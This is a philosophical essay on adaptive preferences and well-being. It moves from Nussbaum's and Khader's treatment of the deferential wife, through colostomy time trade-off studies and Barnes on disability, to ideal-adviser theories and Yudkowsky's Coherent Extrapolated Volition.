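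On this account the Deferential Wife's past matters less than what she is able to do now. Nussbaum holds that governments should secure people's capabilities and let people decide whether to use them. If the wife can earn a living, refuse her husband or leave him, she may go on serving him. If she can't, the government should change that even if she never asks it to. Nussbaum would still think something was wrong if the wife didn't see herself as a citizen equal in worth to others. Hill's Deferential Wife grants that women are equal in ability but consistently puts her own interests second, so she would probably not satisfy Nussbaum on this point.

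Nussbaum's list raises the worry of who gets to write it. She places herself between two extremes. "Subjective welfarism" gives every existing preference equal weight, which would make Jayamma's wages acceptable because she accepts them. "Platonism" disregards what people want altogether. Nussbaum argues for her list independently, but she expects it to largely match what people want when they are informed and not intimidated, and she counts this match as some support for it. This makes the list less arbitrary, but it again raises the question of whose wants to consult, and when.

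Serene Khader combines a standard of flourishing with a prediction about whether a person would change their preference. In her 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a preference is "inappropriately adaptive" if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and we have reason to think they would change it if they thought it over and had better conditions. She keeps the standard of flourishing deliberately modest so that people from different cultures could agree on it.

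If the Deferential Wife is healthy and safe and has friends, her preference may be compatible with basic flourishing, however one-sided the marriage is. If instead she goes without medicine so that her husband can have a better car, Khader would ask whether she would still do this with her own money and a doctor who took her seriously. We can only guess the answer. If her upbringing was so thorough that nothing would change her mind, her preference seems to fall outside Khader's definition, although she goes without the same medicine. Khader expects such women to be rare, because she thinks people tend to seek their own flourishing when they can. If she is right, the definition misses few women, but they are the ones who have adapted most.

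Of these accounts, Nussbaum's and Khader's best explain what is troubling about the widows, because the widows would have been just as ill if they had deliberately resigned themselves to their illness through careful character planning.

### Whether the label does any good

Some philosophers doubt that adaptation is the problem. People fall in love with someone they happened to meet, and most prefer the food they grew up with. If adapting to one's circumstances made a preference suspect, almost every preference would be suspect. Donald Bruckner, in "In Defense of Adaptive Preferences" (2009), argues that many of the preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are rational and worth pursuing. His test for telling the good ones from the bad is whether the person still endorses the preference after thinking about it. If they do, he argues, they have as much reason to act on it as on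 any other.

The Deferential Wife would easily pass Bruckner's test, since she has thought about her role and can defend it. Whether this supports Bruckner depends on where her standards came from. If the upbringing that taught her to serve also taught her what to admire in a woman, her endorsement is not much of a check on that upbringing. Bruckner could rightly reply that everyone's standards come from somewhere, but most people's upbringing doesn't so clearly benefit the people who raised them or whoever they marry.

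Dale Dorsey goes further in "Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring" (2017). He argues that when an adaptive preference seems to deserve less weight, the reason is never that it is adaptive. A rich man who could use any hospital in the city might stop caring about his health on a whim. His indifference isn't adaptive, but it is no better a guide to his health than the widows' was. Dorsey seems right that adaptation isn't what makes a preference bad for someone. It can still be a reason to look more closely, just as a salesman's commission is a reason to check his advice, even though the advice may be good.

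Another objection is that an outsider who decides that a woman's preferences are adaptive can discount anything she says in their defence, because the outsider expected her to defend them. Nussbaum reports that critics often ask of feminists, "Who are they to tell real women what is good for them"? In "Minds of Their Own" (2002), Uma Narayan describes a community of Sufi Muslim women in Delhi who wear the veil. They found it hot and knew that seclusion had deprived them of schooling. They also valued the veil as a sign of modesty and of their family's standing, and knew that going without it would hurt their chances of marriage. Narayan thinks it is a mistake to treat such women as dupes, because they understood that they were striking a bargain on bad terms.

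Khader accepts much of this, but replies that the label should lead to a conversation with the woman and doesn't entitle anyone to overrule her. A development worker who suspects an adaptive preference has to find out what the woman wants and what she is giving up to get it. Suppose a woman always gives her husband the larger share of the food. She may believe that men need much more to eat, in which case she might welcome information from a nurse. Or she may know that she is hungry but also that she would be destitute if he left, in which case a lecture on nutrition would be useless and a bit insulting. There may be nothing wrong with her preferences, and she needs an income. She may also have a reason that the development worker hadn't considered, in which case the worker should drop the suspicion.

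This fits Sen's warning against seeing women as patients rather than agents. He cites Zarina Bhatty's study of women who made cheap cigarettes in Allahabad, most of whom said their families treated them better because they brought in money. Maria Mies found no such benefit among the lace makers of Narsapur. Their lace sold on the world market, but they saw the work as a housewife's pastime. Proper pay might have done more for their self-respect than questioning their preferences.

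Khader's reply is convincing when there is time to talk and nobody else stands to lose. It is less helpful when a woman listens, disagrees, and goes on starving herself, though Khader would keep talking to her and improve the conditions around her. The reply also doesn't explain what a government should do about people its officials will never meet, such as the next generation of girls in the same village.

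### The same preference at sixteen and at forty

Rosa Terlazzo's "Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?" (2017) helps with the case of those girls. It draws on Paul's idea that experience can transform what people value. If so, Terlazzo argues, the same adaptive preference may be good for a person from the perspective of one point in her life and bad for her from another.

Suppose that at sixteen the Deferential Wife could either stay at school or marry. (The numbers here are invented.) If she had stayed at school, she would have become an engineer and valued that life at 20. She married instead, and after twenty-four years of marriage she values serving her family at 12 and a late start in engineering at 5. At forty she is better off as she is, because 12 is more than 5. But the sixteen-year-old would have done better to stay at school, because 20 is more than 12. (This last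 comparison needs the two possible women to share a scale, which is as hard to arrange here as it was for Pettigrew's parents.)

Terlazzo argues that the point doesn't depend on measuring a person's good by what they value. Love and achievement might instead be good for people whether or not they value them. By forty, the wife may have become so skilled at running a household, and so attached to the people in it, that she would find more love and achievement at home than in an office.

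So a government could have excellent reasons to keep girls in school and much weaker ones to disturb their grandmothers' lives. That seems right, and it avoids telling the older women that they have wasted their lives. But at forty the wife still has life ahead of her. If a women's group could bring her to give an independent life a value of 18, she faces a new transformation, much as she did at sixteen. She now gives that life a value of 5 and would refuse it. The self who would thank the group doesn't exist yet, just as the happy parent doesn't exist before the government's nudge.

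### Endorsement after liberation

Nussbaum describes some women whose views did change. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, she met villagers who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme to raise their awareness, they had not thought of themselves as malnourished or felt angry about it. Afterwards they protested to the local authorities for water, electricity and a health visitor. When she asked what had changed most, they answered together, "We are cleaner now," and they would not have chosen to go back.

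The women learned from the programme the standards by which they now approve of it, just as they had learned from poverty to expect nothing. Their approval therefore doesn't show that they see more clearly than their earlier selves did. Nussbaum herself cites Sunstein's argument that people can't justify a law simply by appealing to preferences that the law helped to create. The argument should apply equally to laws and programmes that feminists like. The villagers were also answering a visiting American professor in chorus, which is not much better than a form in 1944 for finding out what people privately think.

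Still, one reason to trust the later answer more is that the villagers approved even though their discontent had risen sharply. They now knew what they were missing, and a government that measured its success by satisfaction would have had to count the programme as a failure. Their approval is therefore harder to explain as a by-product of happiness than the happy parent's is.

They also know both ways of living. Mill gave special weight to people who had tried both liberty and its absence, and thought they would choose liberty. The earlier villagers could not make this comparison, since they "knew no other way". Elster suggests that a want cannot be the product of necessity if the person is free to do otherwise. A woman who has soap and water can stop using them whenever she likes, but few of the villagers could have acted on a wish for clean water before the programme came.

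These reasons favour people who know both lives and can still choose between them, and such people don't always choose liberation. In *Tradition in a Rootless World* (1991), the sociologist Lynn Davidman studied educated, secular American women who had become Orthodox Jews, a way of life with much more traditional roles for women. They had tried independence and found something missing. Vasanti, another of Nussbaum's acquaintances, left a violent husband and now helps other battered women go to the police. Anyone who trusts Vasanti because she has lived both ways should listen to Davidman's women for the same reason.

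Having lived both lives doesn't make someone a fully reliable judge of them either. People remember their old life through the values of their new one, so a convert in either direction may recall the old life as emptier than it was. Asking instead what a woman would want if she fully understood both lives would require somebody to work out the answer for her, and nobody has had both an upbringing that taught them to serve and one that taught them not to.

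For the villagers, this hardly matters. A nurse can weigh a malnourished woman and test her well water, and the results will be the same before and after the woman learns to be angry about them. The same is true of the Singur widows, and of people who adapt to an illness, if the question is how ill they are rather than how good their lives are. But a nurse can't measure whether a wife should put her husband's career before her own. On that question the woman's own view has to count for more, so it matters more how she came to hold it. If the Deferential Wife spent a few years earning her own living and then went back to her old role, her defence of it would deserve more trust than before. A feminist friend who had been sure she would never go back would have to take that defence seriously.

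## Colostomy patients who rate their lives higher than former patients do

The Deferential Wife would earn more trust by trying independence because people who have lived with something seem to know best what it is like. But people who have had a colostomy disagree about how bad it is. In a colostomy, surgeons bring the bowel out through an opening in the abdomen, called a stoma, and waste collects in a bag. Some colostomies are permanent, but surgeons can reverse others, restoring normal bowel function.

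### How much life people would give up

Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, surveyed 195 colostomy patients by post, including 100 whose colostomies had since been reversed, and 567 members of the public over the internet. Current patients, former patients and the public all valued life with a colostomy using the time trade-off method.

Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, describe a typical version of the question. People imagine that they have ten years left to live with a colostomy, and say how much of that time they would give up to have normal bowels for the rest. Someone who would give up at most two years regards eight years without a colostomy as equal to ten years with one, so they value a year with a colostomy at 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8 of a year without. Someone who would give up no time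 values it at 1.

In *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation*, Jeong and Cairns (2016) report that current patients valued life with a colostomy at 0.84 on average, while former patients valued it at 0.64, almost the same as the public's 0.63. These values are equivalent to giving up about 19, 43 and 44 months out of ten years, respectively.

Other surveys have also found gaps between patients and outsiders. Boyd (1990) questioned two groups of rectal cancer patients. One had colostomies after surgery, and the other had radiotherapy and no colostomy. The colostomy patients valued the condition at 0.915 and the radiotherapy patients at 0.804. But because the radiotherapy patients had never had a colostomy, Smith and colleagues' survey is the better test of whether people who have lived with one agree on its value.

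Both groups have lived with and without a colostomy, so we can't settle the disagreement by trusting whoever has lived both ways, as Mill would. Current patients lived without one before their surgery, though for some of them that life was hard, since inflammatory bowel disease is a common reason for the operation. The groups differ in which life they are leading now.

### Why people with the same experience might disagree

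One explanation is that current patients have adapted. Loewenstein and Ubel report that these patients have moods similar to those of people without colostomies. The patients may be claiming to be happier than they are, but the researchers found no sign of this when they tested for it in people with Parkinson's disease. They telephoned them, telling half that the call came from their clinic and the other half that a university was surveying people in the area. The two groups reported equally high life satisfaction. In another study, dialysis patients and healthy people recorded their moods for a week whenever a handheld computer beeped, and the two groups' moods differed only slightly.

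Adaptation has limits, though. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, found that pain patients place a lower value on life with pain than other people do, so outsiders can also underestimate how bad a condition is.

Adaptation also doesn't explain the former patients' answers, since they too had time to get used to the bag. Smith and colleagues suggest that they misremembered their lives with it and relied instead on a theory of how a colostomy must have affected them. This is plausible, but the survey compared different people at one time, so nobody could check a former patient's answer against what that person would have said while they had the colostomy.

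Later studies followed the same patients over time. Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *After Adversity Strikes*, found that new colostomy patients' well-being rose by about four points in a month, but the patients recalled a rise of about nine, remembering the first days as worse than they had said at the time. *Breast cancer survivors' recollection of their quality of life* reports that survivors remembered their earlier health as worse than they had rated it on seven of ten scales. But they remembered their overall quality of life about accurately, and that is closer to what a time trade-off measures. So patients do remember their earlier health as worse than they rated it at the time, but these errors may not be large enough to explain the former patients' answers.

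Former patients may instead remember correctly and have had a worse time. In *Happily Hopeless* (2009), Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed 71 patients after surgery, 41 of whom expected a reversal. Over six months, life satisfaction on a seven-point scale rose from 4.06 to 4.52 among those with permanent colostomies and fell from 4.44 to 3.95 among those with temporary ones, though the fall may be due to chance. Perhaps people who expect a reversal don't try to get used to living with a colostomy. If so, the two groups in the 2006 survey had somewhat different experiences after the same operation.

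The evidence for this is thin, because only 33 patients answered at both the start and the end. Peeters and colleagues, who seem to have studied largely the same patients, found no significant difference between those with permanent and temporary colostomies. Cancer was also a much more common reason for surgery among the permanent patients, who may have thought of the bag as something they had to accept to stay alive.

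Outsiders may also concentrate on what a colostomy would take away and forget how much of their day would stay the same. Loewenstein and Ubel describe an exercise meant to correct this. People recalled good and bad events from their own lives and considered whether their feelings had faded faster than they expected. Afterwards they rated quality of life with paraplegia or an amputated leg more highly. But the exercise made no significant difference when researchers tried it with time trade-offs for four conditions, including colostomy. People could apparently accept that they would be fairly happy with a colostomy and still give up just as many months of life to avoid one.

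This suggests that a time trade-off measures more than a forecast or a memory of happiness. A former patient might accurately remember being content with the bag and still be willing to give up three years of life to avoid having it again. She may value swimming without thinking about leaks, or having the body she has now. *It must be awful for them* offers a related explanation based on prospect theory, an account of how people judge gains and losses relative to their current situation. Normal bowels would be a gain for a current patient, while a colostomy would be a loss for a former one, and people tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size.

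On balance, the data support a mixed explanation. Current patients have adapted, and former patients probably remember their old lives as somewhat worse than they were. But the failure of the exercise suggests that better memories would not eliminate the gap, and that each group is also answering truthfully from its present circumstances. Researchers could test this directly by asking the same people to value a colostomy before and after its reversal, and checking their memories both times.

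### Whose values a health service should use

Health agencies have to make decisions before philosophers settle this question. To compare a hip replacement with a cancer drug, many of them count quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in worse health counts as a fraction of one. If we treat life without a colostomy as full health, the three groups' values have the following consequences.

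| Whose values | Gain from sparing someone ten years with a colostomy | Gain from giving someone ten more years with a colostomy |
|---|---|---|
| Current patients | 1.6 QALYs | 8.4 QALYs |
| Former patients | 3.6 QALYs | 6.4 QALYs |
| The public | 3.7 QALYs | 6.3 QALYs |

Suppose a treatment that spares someone a colostomy for ten years costs £60,000, and the health service will pay up to £30,000 per QALY. (Both amounts are invented.) The treatment costs about £16,000 per QALY by the public's values, so the health service would fund it, but £37,500 by current patients' values, which is over the limit. The better people cope with a condition, the weaker the case for preventing it, but the stronger the case for keeping them alive, as the last column shows.

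In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which treatments to fund. Under its 2022 manual, patients describe their own health, normally on a short questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety or depression. Values from a sample of the public then turn each description into a number. The usual reason for using the public's preferences, according to Jeong and Cairns, is that taxpayers largely pay for the service. Paying gives taxpayers a claim to decide how much to spend, but it doesn't make them experts on living with a stoma.

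This method gives patients more influence than it seems to. The public values a set of questionnaire answers without having to imagine a colostomy, and patients who have adapted may report few problems. In a study by Hamashima that Jeong and Cairns include, the EQ-5D value was 0.836 for people with a stoma and 0.870 for people without one. The difference is only about 0.03, while current patients in the 2006 survey would have given up 16 per cent of their remaining time. The questionnaire may therefore miss things that well-adapted patients still mind, such as the bag itself.

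### Barnes on disabled people's satisfaction

The same gap appears with disability. Bioethics Today's *A Disability Perspective on Advance Directives* describes a "disability paradox": disabled people rate their quality of life nearly as highly as other people rate theirs, but nondisabled people expect it to be much lower. One possible explanation is that disabled people have merely adapted, like the fox who decided the grapes were sour.

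The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues, in *The Minority Body* (2016) and earlier work, that dismissing disabled people's contentment as adaptation begs the question. She holds that being physically disabled is a way of being different and does not by itself make a person worse off. Many disabled people say they are glad to have the bodies they have, and she counts this as evidence for her view. A critic who dismisses their testimony as adaptation needs a way to tell suspect contentment from the ordinary kind, since nearly everyone has got used to the body they were born with. A gay man may have become content with being gay in a town that made it hard, but few people would now say he had merely adapted to a misfortune. The critic treats the disabled person differently because the critic already believes that disability is bad for people, which is the point in dispute.

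Barnes argues that a critic who rejects what disabled people say about their own lives needs evidence beyond the fact that they have adapted. Her argument doesn't require that they are never wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she also points out that people can easily think of a disabled person as a "brave inspiration" but have no ready idea of someone thriving in an unconventional body. This may be one reason outsiders find it so hard to believe that disabled people are content.

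The best reply to patients' high ratings of their lives is to accept them and also consider what the patients would give up for a cure. Loewenstein and Ubel report that colostomy patients, asked how much of ten years they would give up for normal bowels, gave a median answer of 18 months. Many dialysis patients would give up more than half of their remaining years for working kidneys. We can believe these patients when they report normal levels of happiness, and we don't have to assume that their condition is bad, because their willingness to give up so much time is evidence that it is. Loewenstein and Ubel suggest that people care about what they are able to do as well as how they feel.

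This seems right about colostomies and kidney failure. Barnes could answer that some of the burden comes from stigma and badly designed surroundings, but it is hard to blame society for a leaking bag. She could also say that kidney failure is an illness rather than a disability in her sense. The reply is weaker as a general argument against her, because some patients may be unwilling to give up any time even if the average patient would give up some. In *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease*, 103 of 201 patients would not trade any time to improve their current health, though some of them were probably not very ill. Barnes relies on testimony from disabled people who would refuse a free and painless cure, and a colostomy patient's willingness to trade months of life doesn't count against that testimony.

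### Choosing a cochlear implant

Some deaf people would refuse such a cure. A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical signals and sends them directly to the hearing nerve. Many people who have one are glad of it and would hate to lose it. Many deaf people who grew up with a sign language and belong to a community that uses it are glad to be deaf and don't want an implant. Each group can attribute the other's satisfaction to adaptation.

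Neither people deaf from birth nor people who have always heard know what the other condition is like, whereas most colostomy patients could at least remember life before the operation. An adult born deaf who later gets an implant comes to know both conditions, but doesn't know sound the way someone who grew up hearing does. In *Transformative Choices*, Chang (2015) describes the similar case of Mike May, who had been blind for 43 years when an operation partly restored his vision. While blind, he had broken downhill skiing records and worked for the CIA. After the operation, he had trouble recognising Coke cans at the market and holding a conversation while looking at the other person. If he had said whether he preferred being blind or seeing, his answer would have told us little about someone sighted since infancy.

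Parents often have to make this choice for a deaf baby, because implants tend to work best for spoken language when children get them early. The choice is harder then, because a baby has no settled values about hearing for the parents to consult. The child may grow up glad to hear if given an implant, or may grow up in a signing community without one and be just as glad that nobody operated. The parents can expect the child's approval either way, as the government could expect approval whether it nudged someone towards adopting a child or staying childless.

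Parents could still prefer the option that leaves the child more to decide later. If they choose the implant and also make sure the child learns to sign among other deaf people, the child can one day switch the device off and still have a language and a community. A child who grows up without an implant can ask for one at eighteen, but will have missed the years when people learn to understand speech most easily. This favours the implant, but only for parents who are willing to learn to sign.

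## An adviser who knows what every possible life is like

Deaf adults and hearing adults can each tell the parents of a deaf baby about one kind of life, but hardly anyone can describe both from the inside. To say what is good for someone, ideal-adviser theories therefore turn to a judge who doesn't exist, namely the same person with full information about every life open to them. (Pettigrew's nudger relies on a similar figure when working out what a chooser would say under ideal conditions.)

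### From Sidgwick to a dehydrated traveller

The idea comes from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, whom Sobel (2009) quotes in *Subjectivism and Idealization*. Sidgwick suggested that what is desirable for a person is what they would desire if they had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of getting it. Sobel imagines a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and would be unhappy. If someone gave her a list of their differences, she might marry him anyway. With an emotional forecast, she would also feel what it would be like to live with those differences for twenty years.

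Richard Brandt turned the forecast into a procedure in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). In what he called cognitive psychotherapy, a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moment. Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive this process. A fear of all dogs that came from one childhood bite probably would not survive it.

But picturing facts vividly can also destroy harmless desires. Allan Gibbard observed that someone who pictured their fellow diners' digestion vividly enough might never want to eat in company again, but this wouldn't show that dinner parties were bad for them. David Velleman raised a more general difficulty in 1988, which is that the same facts can be presented in words, pictures or figures, and each version may move a person differently. If so, there may be no single answer to what someone would want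 once they had fully considered the facts.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, describes Lonnie, who is travelling abroad, feels miserable and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise he is dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, while plenty of clear fluids would soon make him feel better and even help with his homesickness. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited imagination and flawless reasoning about how to get what he wants. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want the clear fluids, so they are good for Lonnie, however much he would dislike drinking them.

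Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's place, with the same upset stomach and limited knowledge. He doesn't ask what Lonnie-Plus wants for his own life, because their situations are too different. Lonnie-Plus already knows everything and has no wish to learn more, but Lonnie could still benefit from a leaflet about dehydration.

On Railton's account, the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about him, such as his dehydration, his tastes and the drinks he can get, not because Lonnie-Plus wants them. Those facts also explain what Lonnie-Plus would advise. Railton uses them to explain why Tad, a traveller in the same state who happens to want clear fluids, perks up while Lonnie stays listless.

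Lonnie is an easy case, since he and his adviser both want him to feel better and he would presumably stop drinking milk once someone explained the problem. Railton says less about people whose ends change. He specifies in a footnote that something is good for a person at a given time if the relevant facts about them hold at that time, and he leaves aside the issues raised by changing interests. Someone thinking of adopting a child might therefore have one adviser before the adoption and another after it, and the two advisers might disagree as much as the person's earlier and later selves do.

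### An Amish life and a worldly one

David Sobel asked in 1994 how anyone could acquire the knowledge the adviser needs. One of his examples is the life of the Amish, a Christian group who keep apart from the modern world and much of its technology. To adapt his example, suppose a young Amish woman is deciding whether to leave her farm for Chicago. Her adviser has to know what a life in each place is like.

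Descriptions won't be enough to teach the adviser what each life is like, just as they aren't enough to teach someone what durian tastes like. Sobel thought some experiences are "revelatory", as Villiger notes in his survey of work on transformative experience. A person can be vividly aware of all the facts and still miss their importance until they have had the experience. So it seems the adviser has to live the lives, and Sobel considered two ways to do this.

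In the serial model, the adviser lives one life after another and remembers them all, so the earlier lives change the later ones. If she lives in Chicago first, she will arrive on the farm as someone who has had a flat of her own, several boyfriends and a television. She will learn what farm life is like after giving these things up, not what it is like for most Amish people, who never had them. If she starts on the farm, she will only learn what Chicago is like for someone who grew up Amish. The young woman needs to know that if she is thinking of leaving now, but it won't tell her whether she would have been better off growing up in the city. Sobel's simplest example is a first kiss. A person could have had many different first kisses, but after having one, she can't find out what another would have been like as her first.

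Railton hoped to avoid this kind of problem. He suggested that we might work out what Lonnie-Plus would want by adding a few beliefs at a time, since we often know how one new belief would change someone's desires. He acknowledged that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the result, which he called "a big 'if'". But the order of experiences seems to matter a great deal.

In the amnesia model, the adviser forgets each life before starting the next and gets all the memories back at the end. She can now live on the farm without ever having heard of Chicago, and can have a first kiss in each life. But when her memories return, she remembers thinking, as an Amish woman, that city life was vain and lonely and, as a city woman, that farm life was narrow and dull. She needs a point of view from which to rank the two lives, and she now has at least two. Her ranking may change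 depending on whether she is thinking about harvests or jazz clubs.

Real people have this difficulty on a small scale. The former colostomy patients remembered both lives, but they seem to have judged the old one partly from their new circumstances. The adviser could remember every life perfectly and still judge them partly from present circumstances.

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel called the whole approach unworkable. Sobel added that the adviser might go mad from the shock of so many lives, or might be so used to better ones that she would think her actual self better off dead. The blogger Gwern, whose *Against utilitarianism* outlines the argument, dismisses these last two worries as anthropomorphic, because an ideal judge need not be as fragile as a human being. That reply is fair if we only want a good judge of lives. But the theory was supposed to identify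 what the young woman herself would want, and a judge with none of her limitations may have little else in common with her.

Don Loeb reached similar conclusions in 1995, partly on the practical ground that a human being would need several lifetimes to learn everything relevant. Limiting the adviser to the science of the person's own day would make the task easier, but Loeb thought it would make a person's good depend implausibly on when they lived. For example, an adviser in 1850 would not have known that cigarettes cause lung cancer, so it might have recommended smoking to people who would die from it.

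### Whether the adviser still speaks for the person

Even if somebody could make the adviser, people might have no reason to listen to her. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that what is good for someone has to connect with what they care about. In a review of her article, Norlin (1995) gives the example of a person who freely points out their friends' faults. To know how this feels to the friends, the adviser must be able to empathise with them. But the person may have no empathy, and so may not be moved by what an empathetic adviser wants. Norlin compares this person to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of themselves would order the black bottom pie.

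Rosati also doubted that the adviser could have any preference of her own. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream is fairly simple, because eating either one leaves a person's tastes as they were. Someone choosing between a life of sympathy for others and a life of "resolute obtuseness" is also choosing which feelings to develop and which to let fade. To appreciate both lives fully, the adviser would have to become a different sort of person for each. After enough of these changes, she might have no settled personality on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible.

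Her first argument may be the more damaging. Suppose the young Amish woman's adviser exists and clearly prefers that she leave for Chicago. When the young woman asks why, the adviser says that she would come to love her independence. But she already knew that people who leave often do, and she is afraid of becoming someone who cares more about independence than about God. The adviser's extra knowledge gives her no reason to stop being afraid, just as the happy parent's love for their child gave the childless person no reason to accept the nudge.

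Several philosophers have tried to bring the adviser closer to the person. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu argues that a person's ideals help motivate them, so the adviser should consider the kind of person they want to be. This helps with someone who is obtuse and wishes they weren't, because the empathetic adviser speaks for an ideal they already have, but it doesn't help with someone who is proud of being obtuse.

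In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Robert Noggle likewise holds that the standards for judging a life must not be completely alien to the person who lives it. He gives priority to desires the person identifies with more strongly. If this priority were a condition for deciding which changes count, an adviser could ignore a craving the person disowned but not their faith. The young woman could then trust her adviser, but mainly because the adviser would have to start from her current values. An adviser who started from the values she would have after ten years in Chicago could meet the same condition.

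Another response is to give the adviser less information. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts on which the adviser knows everything about the person's options. If the adviser knows only what the person is capable of knowing, she needn't become a chameleon. Rosati herself describes a modest version, in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Most people are roughly like this adviser when they are well rested and have read about their options. She can tell Lonnie not to drink the milk. But she doesn't know what leaving the farm is like, and philosophers introduced the all-knowing adviser to supply that knowledge.

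Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, limits the adviser in a different way. The adviser can't want a person to want something irrationally, so the person must have some rational way to acquire the desire. What the adviser can reasonably want for them therefore depends on what she could reliably tell them. Lonnie's adviser could explain enough in a few sentences. The young woman's adviser may know something about city life that nobody could explain to a person who has never left the farm, and on Shemmer's view the adviser can't base her advice on it.

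Another response is to keep the all-knowing adviser and accept that she will sometimes be wrong. Gwern argues that Sobel's argument depends on the adviser never making a mistake, and that no moral theory could meet that standard. Stephen Campbell, whose 2006 thesis Gwern summarises, would have the adviser compare lives two at a time and use a points system to handle ties and inconsistent rankings. The result would be accurate but not perfectly precise, much as people can find out which ice cream they like best even though each spoonful affects the taste of the next. A commenter on Gwern's post says they can easily rank a day spent with a good book above a day spent being beaten up by baboons. Another suggests that when informed versions of a person disagree about which of two lives they prefer, neither life is better for that person.

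These are good replies to the claim that the theory is unworkable, since most possible lives are probably easy to rank and a theory of well-being can leave some comparisons open. But accepting them means giving up on the adviser as a way to settle conflicts between a person's selves. She would probably leave open the comparison between the farm and Chicago, and perhaps the one between parenthood and childlessness, because these lives change the standards people use to judge them.

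### Why idealize at all

David Enoch challenged the theory on different grounds in "Why Idealize?" (2005), which Sobel (2009) sets out and tries to answer. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to clean their watch and check its battery, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch made it three o'clock by pointing to three, there would be no reason to improve it, since whatever it showed would be correct. Enoch argues that, similarly, if something is good for a person because they want it, as these theories hold, there seems to be no reason to improve their wants first. If we do have a reason to improve them, that suggests we are using them to detect what was already good for the person.

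Sobel replies that the information improves a person's grasp of what they are choosing. Researchers who want to find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best might vary the order of the samples and have the person rinse their mouth between them, so that a lingering taste isn't mistaken for the flavour being tested. They can do this without any view about which flavour the person ought to like. In Sobel's terms, someone who wants to marry a person they have badly misjudged really wants the marriage they have falsely imagined, not the marriage as it would be.

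This seems a good answer for ice cream, where tasting more flavours doesn't change what the person looks for in a dessert. It is less clear that the answer works for whole lives. Sobel says that an idealization loses this justification to the extent that it can't provide a perfect forecast, and fifteen years earlier he had argued that nobody could provide one for all the lives a person might lead. He calls informed-desire accounts the most plausible view available, but acknowledges that serious criticisms remain.

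Enoch's challenge also looks harder to meet when the forecast changes a person's ends. If a month in Chicago makes the young woman lose her faith, her new desires are better informed about Chicago. But we can't tell from her greater knowledge whether they are better desires for her to act on.

### Extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, applied a similar idea to machines in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He asked what a very powerful AI system should do if its designers can't list everything people care about. He proposed that it act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wished to be, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond he wants, but the diamond is in box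 B, so someone who wants to help him will give him box B.

Yudkowsky knew that most cases are harder than Fred's. He used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain to someone why their extrapolated self wants what it wants. In Fred's case, one sentence would be enough. If the extrapolated self is so advanced that the actual person would find it alien, the distance is very great, and Yudkowsky saw this as a reason for caution. His concern is close to Rosati's worry that people may have no reason to care about what their adviser cares about.

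Commenters on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post, point out that Railton tries to say what a person's good is, while Yudkowsky wants an AI system to have a workable way of finding out. Enoch's watch is therefore less of a problem for Yudkowsky, because it makes sense to clean a watch that one is only using to tell the time. Sobel's question about how to compare lives still applies, since an AI system advising the young woman would have to compare the farm with Chicago.

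In his comments on the post, Yudkowsky replies to Sobel. The system would build a model of how a person makes decisions, replace the person's false beliefs with its own better ones, and see what the model then chooses. If the person is about to drink a glass of bleach that they think is water, the model will choose water. Such a model would not need amnesia, because it could examine many possible lives without having lived any of them. It also wouldn't think that the person would be better off dead. Yudkowsky suspects that this worry comes from the tendency to weigh losses more than gains, which may also have affected the former colostomy patients. An ordinary life would look like a huge loss to the adviser, but a consistent model would value the life itself rather than the size of the loss.

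He also denies that the best judge of a life is always someone who has led it. If he were addicted to heroin, he says, he would think heroin a great idea, but he doesn't want a system to treat the strength of that craving as a reason to give him the drug. He would prefer it to use his current values to evaluate possible future experiences, including the experience of having new desires and satisfying them. This further restricts which changes count, and it gives most of the authority to the present self. It seems clearly right about heroin. But if the young woman now holds the values of the farm, the system would evaluate Chicago by them, and if she had grown up in Chicago, it would evaluate the farm by the city's values.

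To settle conflicting verdicts, Yudkowsky favours a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which different views send delegates to an imaginary parliament. Many versions of the young woman could vote on whether she should stay. But somebody has to decide which versions get seats, and Pettigrew's weights have the same problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 per cent of the versions who reflect on the farm would vote to stay, as would 30 per cent of those who reflect in the city. If each group has half the seats, 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 30 = 60 per cent vote to stay. If the farm group has a quarter of the seats, 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 30 = 45 per cent do, and she should leave.

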